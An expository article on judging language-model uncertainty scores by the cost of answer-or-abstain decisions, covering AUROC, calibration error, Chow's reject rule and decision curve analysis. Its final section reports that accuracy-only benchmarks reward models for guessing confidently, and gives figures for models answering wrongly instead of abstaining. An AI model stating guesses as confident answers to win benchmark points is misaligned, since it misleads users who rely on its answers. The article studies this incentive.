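# Judging uncertainty scores by the cost of the decisions they drive

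## What uncertainty scores are and how they are used

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it answers questions, its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones. An uncertainty score is a number attached to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Many methods instead report a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability that the answer is correct.

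Accuracy alone does not tell a user which answers to trust. Two models may both be right 90% of the time. If one of them gives low confidence to the 10% it gets wrong, its user can check those answers, while the other model's user has to check everything or nothing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make this argument, and they also looked at how often developers publish the relevant numbers. They read the reports and model cards for nine model releases, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3 among them. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, and none gave a measure of how well confidence matched correctness. (They offer this as an illustration and concede that they may have missed isolated cases.)

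### Where the scores come from

A classifier that picks from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", gives each option a probability, and the probability of the option it picks can serve as its confidence. Free-form answers have no such list, and different strings can mean the same thing, as "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" do, so researchers have had to build confidence scores in other ways.

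The uncertainty score that takes the least computation comes from the probability of the generated text. The model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the geometric mean of those probabilities can serve as the confidence in the whole answer. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, objects that this number mixes uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. If a model puts most of its probability on one city as the answer but splits it among three ways of phrasing the sentence, the answer will get a lower score than it deserves.

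Disagreement among sampled answers reflects meaning more closely. The user asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and uses the share of samples that give the most common answer as the confidence. If seven out of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. Semantic entropy refines this by first grouping the samples by meaning, putting two answers together when each implies the other, and then measuring how widely the samples spread over the groups.

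A model can also state its confidence as a number, such as "80%", if the prompt asks for one. Some researchers instead have a second model rate the hedging words in the answer ("probably", "might"). Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on multiple-choice questions and found that these ratings gave better scores than stated numbers or token probabilities.

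Lastly, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers computed inside the model to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong. In the simplest version, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as its baseline, the language model stays frozen and the probe learns one weight for each number in one internal layer at one token position.

In practice, the choice of score often depends on how much access the user has to the model. A probe needs the model's internals, but many commercial models are available only through an interface that hides both the internals and the token probabilities. Sampling works with any model but requires multiple calls per question. When several scores are available, they are not interchangeable. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy while its stated confidences do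 not, or the reverse.

### Labelling answers right or wrong

To test an uncertainty score, an evaluator runs the model on questions with reference answers and labels each response right or wrong. A string comparison is enough to label multiple-choice answers. Free-form answers require a judgment, such as whether "the Aussie capital" counts as "Canberra". Another program now usually makes that judgment.

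Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 91% used an automated judge to label answers. The judge was usually another language model, and otherwise a measure of word overlap or similarity. Only 14 of these 61 papers checked the judge against people. Ilia and Aziz then collected human labels for the answers of four small models and ranked seven scoring methods twice, once with the human labels and once with the automated ones. When the judge agreed well with people, the method that was best by the human labels had an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 under the automated labels. With poor judges, its average rank was 4.4 or worse in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set. Human labels are also imperfect, since two annotators agreed closely on plain trivia questions (a kappa of 0.88, where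 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on ambiguous ones (0.75).

Random labelling mistakes do less harm to a comparison of uncertainty methods than systematic ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that, given enough answers, randomly flipped labels pull every method's result toward chance without changing the ranking, whereas a judge that errs on particular kinds of answer can favour one method over another. A researcher can therefore make a method look better by choosing which labelling function to use. When Ielanskyi and colleagues chose the one that most favoured perplexity, a score derived from token probabilities, it ranked in the top three in 44% of cases, up from about 13% under their reference labels. Long answers are harder to label because a paragraph can be partly right, as a small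 human check in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found.

### Answering, abstaining, deferring

Once a system has a confidence for an answer, it can answer by showing the user what the model wrote, abstain by giving no answer, or defer. Deferring means passing the question to a larger model, a search tool or a person, which takes extra money or time. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists all of these as uses for the scores it tests. Usually, the system answers when the confidence is at or above a cut-off and abstains or defers otherwise. The costs of the possible outcomes determine where the cut-off should be.

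### Two methods, the same 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Two methods, A and B, score these answers but cannot change them, so the methods can differ only in their scores.

| Method | Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 50 | 48 | 2 | 96% |
| A | 0.95 | 30 | 17 | 13 | 57% |
| A | 0.90 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
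| B | 0.90 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| B | 0.50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

Method A sorts the answers well, with almost all of its top group right and most of its bottom group wrong. But its scores are far too high, and it gives 0.90 to answers that are right a quarter of the time. Method B sorts more coarsely, but its scores exactly match the share of answers that are right. Method A is better on what researchers call ranking quality, which is how well a score puts right answers above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. Method B is better on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence agrees with the share of answers that are right at that confidence.

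The standard measure of ranking quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong answer, with ties counting as half. The example has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under method A, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,599 pairs and ties in 392, so its AUROC is (1,599 + 196) / 2,100 = 0.855. Under method B, the right answer has higher confidence in 1,125 pairs and ties in 850, so its AUROC is 0.738. Perfect ranking would give 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

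AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their numerical values. If method A had given 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, its AUROC would still be 0.855. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing scores on different scales, and about 60% of the papers in Ilia and Aziz's survey report it. But it averages over all possible cut-offs, which can hide poor results at the cut-off a system uses. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented names and other details in long answers. The best probes had AUROCs of around 0.9, but at a cut-off that flagged 10% of the genuine items, they caught only about two-thirds of the invented ones.

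The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by group size. Method A has gaps of 0.03, 0.383 and 0.65, so its ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.383 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.26. Both of method B's gaps are zero, so its ECE is zero. Real scores take many values, so their ECE also depends on how the evaluator draws the groups.

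ECE does not measure whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones. A third method that gave 0.70 to all 100 answers would also have an ECE of zero, but it would be useless for deciding which of them to show. For this reason *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports AUROC as well as ECE. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reflect both properties at once. On real models, Tao and colleagues found that good calibration did not guarantee good ranking, and Wang and Zhang's benchmark shows a contrast similar to that between methods A and B. They applied eleven sampling-based methods to identical answers. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples, had the highest average AUROC (0.783) and an ECE of 0.151, while Inverse-Entropy had the lowest AUROC (0.756) and the best ECE (0.120). The difference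 in ECE is weaker evidence than the difference in AUROC. Many of these methods do not produce probabilities, and Wang and Zhang usually had to map the raw scores onto the range from 0 to 1 first, so the ECE partly measures the mapping.

A third measure, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), is based on abstention. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The AURC is the average of the error rates for the most confident answer, the two most confident answers, and so on until all the answers are included. A lower AURC is better. Under method A, the error rate is 4% when the system answers the 50 questions with the highest confidence, 19% at 80 and 30% at 100. Under method B, it is 10% at 50 and 30% at 100. With tied answers in random order, the AURC is 0.108 for A and 0.162 for B.

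AURC depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a score based on agreement among samples. On trivia questions, the score ranked answers worse than chance (AUROC 0.366), and its AURC was 0.887. On school mathematics problems, it ranked answers slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.540), but its AURC was worse (0.972) because the model got nearly every problem wrong.

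The averaging gives more weight to errors near the top of the list, because they count in every later error rate. Among 100 answers, a mistake in first place adds 0.052 to the AURC and a mistake in last place adds 0.0001. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this as a defect and proposes a replacement that gives less weight to high-confidence errors. AURC also doesn't account for how serious each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC even when one puts its serious mistakes near the top of the list and the other puts minor ones there.

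### Which method should a user want?

Method A has better AUROC and AURC, and method B has better ECE. Suppose the user trusts the confidences as stated and wants to see only answers with a confidence of at least 0.75. Under A, every answer meets this threshold, so the user sees 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Under B, only the 0.90 group meets it, so the user sees 45 right and 5 wrong. Switching from B to A therefore adds 25 right answers and 25 wrong ones.

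In a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers, the 25 extra right answers are a gain. If the questions are about drug doses, 25 extra wrong answers could do far more harm than 25 extra right ones do good, and the user should prefer B. The AUROCs and ECEs are the same in both cases.

The choice also depends on what the user has learned about the scores. Someone who has seen enough labelled answers from method A will know that its score of 0.95 means little better than even odds of being right, and can set the cut-off at 0.99. That yields 48 right answers and 2 wrong, which beats B's 45 and 5 however bad an error is. A user who takes A's scores at face value will not get the benefit of its better ranking. *BAS* (2026) argues more generally that a confidence score is useful to the extent that it supports good decisions to answer or abstain, for people with different tolerances for risk. To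 choose between A and B, the user first has to decide how bad a wrong answer is, compared with how good a right one is and how bad it is to give none.

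## Answering or abstaining when errors have a price

A scoring rule can give a right answer 1 point, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention 0. The penalty λ (lambda) is the number of right answers needed to make up for one wrong one. It is zero in a pub quiz without deductions and might be 50 or more for questions about drug doses.

If an answer has probability p of being right, showing it earns p − (1 − p)λ points on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so showing the answer pays when p − (1 − p)λ is at least zero, which rearranges to

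p ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. Exactly at the threshold, answering and abstaining are worth the same. A threshold also implies a penalty, λ = t/(1 − t), so someone who wants an answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right is treating one error as cancelling nine right answers.

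The threshold t depends only on the costs, so a better model or score changes which answers clear it but not its value. For a single known penalty, the system only has to determine which side of t each answer falls on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8, where the decision is the same whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

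### Methods A and B in points

In the example, showing all 100 answers earns 70 − 30λ points, which is −20 when λ = 3. The threshold is then 0.75. If the user treats method A's confidences as probabilities of being right, every answer meets the threshold, so A also earns −20 points. Method B shows 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, which earns 45 − 15 = 30 points.

Method A does better after recalibration, which replaces each raw score with the share of labelled answers at that score that were right. Its scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 become 0.96, 0.57 and 0.25. Only the first group, with 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones, is now above the 0.75 cut-off. Answering only that group earns 48 − 6 = 42 points, the same as keeping the raw scores and raising the cut-off to 0.99. According to theoretical work cited in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff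 and colleagues, 2025), choosing the best cut-off for a badly calibrated score amounts, in general, to recalibrating it.

Points per 100 questions at four penalties:

| Penalty λ | Threshold t | Answer everything | A at face value | B | A recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.20 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −20 | −20 | 30 | 42 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −530 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

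At λ = 1/4 the scores make no difference. The threshold is 0.2, and even the worst group under method A is right 25% of the time, so the system shows every answer whichever method it uses.

A score can improve on a fixed policy only when some answers fall on each side of the threshold. For recalibrated A, the lowest group has a probability of 0.25, which is the threshold for λ = 1/3, and the highest has 0.96, which is the threshold for λ = 24. Every answer is worth showing when λ is below 1/3, and none is when λ is above 24, so Method A can improve decisions only between those values. Method B sorts answers more coarsely, into groups at 0.5 and 0.9, so it can improve decisions only when λ is between 1 and 9, and can't help someone with a penalty of 1/2 or 15.

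The upper limit of 24 is very uncertain because it is based on only 48 right answers out of 50. A standard 95% interval for the true share of right answers runs from about 0.87 to 0.99, which corresponds to penalties from about 6 to about 90. The example also recalibrates A and scores it on the same 100 answers, which makes A look slightly better than it is. A developer who cares about very high penalties needs many labelled answers in the most confident group, because a few errors there decide whether the system should answer at all.

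### What the score adds

The 62.5 points at λ = 1/4 come entirely from the model's accuracy. The value of the score is the difference between the points earned by the system that uses it and those earned by the better of two policies that ignore it, always answering and always abstaining. In the example, always answering earns 70 − 30λ and always abstaining earns 0, so always answering is better up to λ = 7/3 and always abstaining is better above that.

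At λ = 3 the value is 42 points for recalibrated A and 30 for B. At λ = 1 it is 10 for recalibrated A and zero for B, although B still earns 40 points. The value is greatest at λ = 7/3, where it is 43.3 for recalibrated A and 33.3 for B. At that penalty the threshold equals the model's overall accuracy of 0.70. Below it, the best policy without a score is to always answer, which loses 30 points for every unit increase in λ. A system that withholds some of the wrong answers loses fewer, so the value grows as λ rises. Above it, the best policy without a score is to always abstain, which loses nothing as λ rises, so the value shrinks. A score is therefore most useful when, without it, using the model and abstaining would earn about the same.

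A badly calibrated score can have a negative value. At λ = 3, a user who trusts A's stated probabilities gets −20 points and would do better never to consult the model. Well-calibrated scores can't have a negative value on average, since every answer they let through has a non-negative expected return. But miscalibration doesn't always make a score less useful. At λ = 20 the threshold is just above 0.95, so only A's 0.99 group exceeds it, and trusting A's stated probabilities earns 8 points while the perfectly calibrated B earns none. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) argue more generally that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful, and that a somewhat miscalibrated system can be worth more than a calibrated one that carries little information. They recommend judging probabilities by the cost of the decisions that follow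 from them, which can include abstaining.

### Chow's reject option

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation studied machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on documents such as cheques. When the print had deteriorated, the machine could name the most likely character or reject it as unreadable. Chow assigned a cost to each outcome, highest for errors and lowest for correct readings, and derived the rule that minimizes expected cost. In a 1970 sequel, Chow put the rule in the form people still use. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers.

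In the 1970 version, the machine accepts its best guess when the probability of that guess is at least 1 minus

(cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

This fraction is the rejection cost γ (gamma), which Chow wrote as t. If a correct reading costs −1 (a gain of one point), a rejection costs 0 and an error costs λ, then γ = 1/(1 + λ). The machine accepts when the probability is at least 1 − γ = λ/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold rule as before.

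The two versions differ only in their units. Subtracting each outcome's points from 1 and dividing by 1 + λ gives Chow's costs, which are 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and γ for an abstention. At λ = 3, where γ = 0.25, answering everything costs 0.30 per question, method B costs 0.175 and recalibrated A costs 0.145. These costs correspond to the earlier scores of −20, 30 and 42 points, respectively.

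Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) show in *ECUASn* why Chow's rule still applies to a language model, which has no fixed list of options. The best decision takes two steps, choosing the candidate answer with the lowest expected cost and then rejecting it if that cost is greater than γ. When every wrong answer has the same cost, scaled to 1, the expected cost is one minus the probability that the answer is right, so the second step needs only a confidence. Other scores can't be compared with γ directly. Entropy, for example, is the right quantity for a different cost function, so a semantic entropy would first have to be converted into a probability of being wrong.

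Chow's 1970 paper also gives a way to check the probabilities. If they are accurate, every accepted item has at most a γ chance of being wrong, so the error rate among accepted items should not exceed γ. Method A's scores, taken at face value, fail this check at λ = 3, where γ is 25% but 30% of the accepted answers are wrong. A user could tell from this, without a calibration plot, that A's scores are too high.

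Chow also proved that the error rate can be calculated from the curve of how many items the machine rejects at each threshold, without anyone identifying the errors. This was useful in 1970 because finding errors took human inspection, while the machine could count its own rejections. For method B, half the answers carry a 10% risk and half carry 50%, so the calculation gives 30 errors in 100, which is the true number. Taking method A's probabilities at face value gives 4. The theorem assumes that the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when they are not, Chow's rule itself is no longer the best one, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of item. The equivalent for a language model would be a separate threshold for each subject in which its confidence is off by a different amount.

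### The same calculation in medicine

Doctors who use a model to predict disease face a similar choice. Treating a patient who has the disease brings a profit P, and treating one who doesn't brings a loss L. If the patient has the disease with probability p, treatment is worthwhile when pP is greater than (1 − p)L. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the threshold probability L/(L + P) from this condition. Dividing the numerator and denominator by P, and writing λ for L/P, gives λ/(1 + λ).

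The method that medical statisticians built on this threshold is decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It measures a model by its net benefit, which *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces back to a profit-and-loss formula of Peirce's. The net benefit at a threshold t is

(true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

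Among the patients a model marks for treatment, those with the disease are true positives and those without it are false positives. For a language model, "treat" becomes "release the answer" and "has the disease" becomes "the answer is right". It is odd for the disease to stand for the good case, but this doesn't change the arithmetic. A true positive is then a right answer that the user sees, and a false positive is a wrong one. The weight t/(1 − t) is the penalty λ. For recalibrated A at t = 0.75, the net benefit is (48 − 2 × 3)/100 = 0.42, and multiplying by 100 gives the 42 points in the table.

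Decision curve analysis also compares each model with two defaults, treating all patients and treating none (*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*), which correspond to always answering and always abstaining. The value of a score is therefore its net benefit minus that of the better default. Medical researchers usually plot the net benefit of the model and both defaults over a range of thresholds, so that readers can see whether the model is worth using at their own threshold.

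They adopted the method because the usual statistics can conflict, much as they do for methods A and B. *Decision curve analysis*, an article on confidence intervals for net benefit, gives the example of two models for predicting the result of a prostate biopsy. One had the better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated. A clinician can't choose between the models from these statistics alone, because they don't include what happens to patients after a wrong prediction.

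Flores and colleagues connect net benefit to regret, which here means the shortfall from perfect decisions. In the example, perfect decisions would release the 70 right answers and none of the wrong ones, scoring 70 points at any penalty. At λ = 3, the regret is 28 points for recalibrated A and 40 for B. Flores and colleagues measure regret on a different scale, with a cost of t for releasing a wrong answer and 1 − t for withholding a right one, but they prove that at a fixed threshold it carries the same information as net benefit. They also prove that for a calibrated model the best threshold equals the cost ratio.

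### Choosing the penalty

Evaluators who don't choose a penalty often set one implicitly by reporting accuracy. Flores and colleagues show that accuracy is equivalent to regret with equal costs for both kinds of mistake, which means λ = 1 when the decision is whether to release or withhold an answer. In the example, recalibrated A makes 80 correct decisions at that penalty (65 right answers shown and 15 wrong ones withheld) and B makes 70. The difference of 10 equals the difference in points. Flores and colleagues also used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in more than half the papers. They consider equal costs unrealistic in most applications. In prostate cancer screening, for instance, a missed cancer can kill, while a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes impotence.

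A direct way to choose λ is to ask the people affected how likely to be right an answer must be before they prefer it to no answer. Medical researchers define the threshold probability the same way, as the lowest probability at which a doctor or patient would opt for the intervention. This question is easier to answer than "how many right answers make up for one wrong one?", and the reply determines λ. Replies will differ, since *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio of harms subjective and expects it to vary between clinicians and between patients.

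The penalty can instead be based on consequences, which depend on what the user does after the system abstains. Suppose the user then guesses and is right with probability g. The guess scores g − (1 − g)λ on average, and a system answer that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p)λ. The system's answer is better whenever p is greater than g, whatever the value of λ. A pharmacist who would be right 95% of the time unaided should see only answers that are at least 95% likely to be right, while someone who would guess right 40% of the time benefits from an answer that is 50% likely to be right. The original threshold of λ/(1 + λ) applies to users who do nothing when the system abstains.

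The harm from a wrong answer depends on whether the user believes it. Suppose an unnoticed error carries a penalty of 10 points. If the system presents its answers as certain and the user acts on them unchecked, λ is 10 and the threshold is 0.91. If it shows a warning that leads the user to check, and the user catches eight errors in ten, the average penalty falls to 2 and the threshold to 0.67, ignoring the time spent checking. A developer therefore has to decide how the system will display its answers in order to set the penalty.

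Some errors are also more serious than others. Chow's 1957 paper already allowed for this. Reading a four as an asterisk, for example, may be less serious than reading it as a nine, because nobody would mistake an asterisk for a sum of money. Estienne and colleagues compare γ with the expected cost of the answer, which weights each possible error by its severity. An answer with a 5% chance of a fatal mistake can therefore fail this test while one with a 30% chance of a misspelled name passes.

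Penalties that vary by question fit into the same rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the individual case, so each case has its own threshold. Suppose that half the questions in every group of the example are casual, with λ = 1/4, and half are consequential, with λ = 5.75, for an average penalty of 3. A system that applies the single threshold of 0.75 to everything earns 42 points with recalibrated A and 30 with B, as before. If it uses a threshold of 0.20 for casual questions and 0.85 for consequential ones, it earns 49.5 with A and 39.4 with B. B's gain of 9.4 points is not far short of the 12 points it would gain by switching to recalibrated A, so working out which questions are dangerous can help nearly as much as using a better score.

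In many applications nobody knows the costs of errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore replaces them with limits on how often the system may abstain. A manager may find it easier to say "abstain on no more than half the questions" than to name a penalty. But such a limit can be consistent with a very wide range of penalties. Under recalibrated A, answering exactly the top 50 questions is the best policy for any λ from about 1.3 to 24. The same limit would therefore suit both a trivia game and some medical uses, and the manager would not know which of these penalties they had chosen. Estienne and colleagues prefer to let the user set γ where possible. For developers who have to compare systems beforehand, they prefer to average over its possible values.

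### When the premises fail

The scheme gives an abstention 0 points, but the user has usually lost time and still lacks an answer. Chow's formula already includes a loss for rejection, and the points scheme can include one too, because only the differences between outcomes affect the decision. If abstaining loses K points, a right answer scores 1 + K more than abstaining and a wrong one scores λ − K less, so the effective penalty is (λ − K)/(1 + K). With λ = 3 and K = 0.5, the effective penalty is 1.67 and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.625. With K = 1, the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

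Including a penalty K for abstaining can change which scores are useful. At λ = 3 with no abstention penalty, recalibrated A has a value of 42 points and B a value of 30. At K = 0.5, the values are 37 and 25. At K = 1, A's value is 20 and B's is zero, because showing the answers in B's weaker group now scores the same as withholding them. An evaluation that ignores the abstention penalty will overstate the benefit of scores like B.

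The rule also assumes that losses add up, so the system can decide each question separately. Flores and colleagues call this independence and contrast it with a fixed quota, such as a limited number of intensive care beds. Under a quota, the threshold rule no longer applies, and the system should take the top-ranked cases whatever their probabilities. If a service must answer exactly 50 of the 100 questions, method A gives 48 right answers and 2 wrong ones without recalibration, and its overconfidence does no harm.

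Additivity also fails when one error spoils a larger piece of work. Suppose a report combines ten answers, each with a 0.96 probability of being right. At λ = 3, every answer clears the threshold. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is only 0.66, and a reader for whom a single mistake makes the report worthless should not receive it. The remedy is to apply the rule to the whole report, using the probability that it contains no errors and a penalty for a flawed report. The mathematics stays the same, but scoring is harder because the system now needs a confidence for the whole report. Losses from abstentions may not be additive either. A user who has met five abstentions in a row may stop using the system, so the loss from a sixth depends on the earlier ones, which a constant K does not capture.

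The last premise is that the user cares only about the average number of points. Many people would turn down a bet that is slightly favourable on average if the possible loss were large enough. Chow's 1957 paper allows the losses to be in dollars or in units of utility, which measure how good or bad each outcome is for the user. If the points measure utility, λ already includes the user's dislike of large losses, but if they are money, λ needs adjusting. Suppose someone has $1,000, and gains $100 from a right answer and loses $300 from a wrong one. In dollars, λ is 3. If their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common assumption in economics, the loss weighs 3.74 times as much as the gain, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.79. For someone with $100,000 and the same stakes, the threshold stays at 0.75.

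Averages are also a better guide when there are many small decisions. Over a fresh set of 100 similar questions with independent errors, recalibrated A would have an expected total of 42 points at λ = 3, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, and B would have an expected total of 30, with a standard deviation of about 8.5. A cautious user has no reason to prefer B, since it has the lower average and the wider spread. However, this calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If a model gives the same wrong dose to every patient who asks about a certain drug, a hundred answers average out the risk no better than one, and the operator should set the penalty by the total harm to all of those patients.

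## Benchmarks that deduct points for wrong answers, and how models respond

A benchmark that reports only accuracy sets the penalty λ to zero. This makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ) zero, so answering raises the expected score however small the chance of being right. In the example, using method B to withhold the 50 weaker answers lowers accuracy over the 100 questions from 70% to 45%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would place a system that withholds these answers below one that answers everything, although withholding them scores 50 points more at λ = 3.

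Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that grading answers only as right or wrong helps to explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that when a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right and abstaining has none. They also checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields). Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response from 1 to 10, and its rubric may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

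*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answers slightly more questions correctly, but it attempts almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. With one point deducted per wrong answer (λ = 1), o4-mini would score below −50 points per 100 questions.

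Kalai and colleagues also claim that developers pass this pressure on to their models, because they use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and architectures. That is plausible, but their evidence shows only that the incentive exists, not how much of the problem it causes.

Some questions have no findable answer, so even more accurate models will need to abstain. The preprint also gives a statistical reason why a model that has only been trained to predict text will make mistakes. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

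### Stating the penalty in the question

The American SAT used to deduct points for wrong answers, and India's engineering entrance exams have done so too. In 2022, Whitehead and colleagues proposed a similar score, called effective reliability, for systems that answer questions about images. A system earns an answer's accuracy score if the answer is at least partly right, loses a fixed penalty if it is entirely wrong, and gets zero for abstaining.

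Systems usually aren't told about scoring rules of this kind, so they have to answer without knowing the penalty for an error. The first change Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the rule in the question. Their suggested wording begins "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the scoring, in which a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The deduction is the penalty λ for threshold t. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which should be 3.) A threshold of zero gives ordinary accuracy, and the instruction can then be to make a best guess.

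One developer might tune a model to abstain when it is less than 50% sure, and another might set the cutoff at 90%. If the questions don't state the penalty for wrong answers, which model scores higher depends on the penalty the evaluator chose. If they do state it, a single model can be best at every penalty by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds the threshold that the penalty implies, and abstaining otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. An evaluator can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds, without asking the model for its confidence.

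Their second change is to apply the rule to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test has little influence if a model that guesses still scores best on all the other benchmarks.

The 2026 *Nature* paper calls these questions "open rubric" and offers an equivalent version in which a right answer earns 1, an error 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives the version with penalties. Kalai and colleagues think credit for abstaining is easier to understand than a penalty for errors. If abstaining earns 75% of the marks, a test-taker should guess only when more than 75% sure.

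### How the scores change

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple consistency check for reducing errors, to see how open rubrics would affect a developer's choices. In the check, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The first two columns of figures come from questions with no mention of scoring, and the last two from questions that include the scoring rule. All figures are points per 100 questions, so at λ = 0 they equal accuracy.

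| Model | Consistency check | Unstated, λ = 0 | Unstated, λ = 1 | Stated, λ = 0 | Stated, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | no | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | yes | 61 | 52 | 73 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | no | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 42 | 28 | 51 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | no | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Grok 4 | yes | 36 | 21 | 51 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 34 | 14 | 47 | 17 |

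When the questions don't mention scoring, the check lowers every model's accuracy but raises every model's score at λ = 1. Subtracting the score column from the accuracy column gives the number of errors. For GPT-5, the check reduces wrong answers from 44 to 14 per 100 but also loses 7 right ones, so it improves the score at any penalty above about 0.23. For Gemini 3 Pro, it avoids 19 wrong answers and loses 10 right ones, so the penalty must be above about 0.53. A developer who cares about errors at least half as much as right answers would therefore adopt the check for almost any of these models, while one who looks only at accuracy would reject it for all four.

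When the rule is stated, the check also helps at λ = 0, but this is partly by design. A model told to guess has no reason to abstain, so in that condition the check picks the better of the two answers instead.

The penalty also reorders the models. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, but it abstained on about a third of the questions and moves ahead of both once the penalty λ reaches just under 1. When the questions state the penalty, Claude Opus 4.5 is last again, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 improve much more. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and warn that this was not a controlled comparison of models, so the order matters less than how easily it changes.

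Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience that deducts one point for each wrong answer (λ = 1). According to the blog Live in the Future, a second-hand source, GPT-5.5 reached 57% accuracy on it in April 2026, the highest of any model up to then. On the questions it did not get right, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining. That works out to roughly 38 wrong answers per 100 questions and a score of about 19. At a penalty above 1.5, GPT-5.5 would have scored less than a model that never answered.

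### RiskEval

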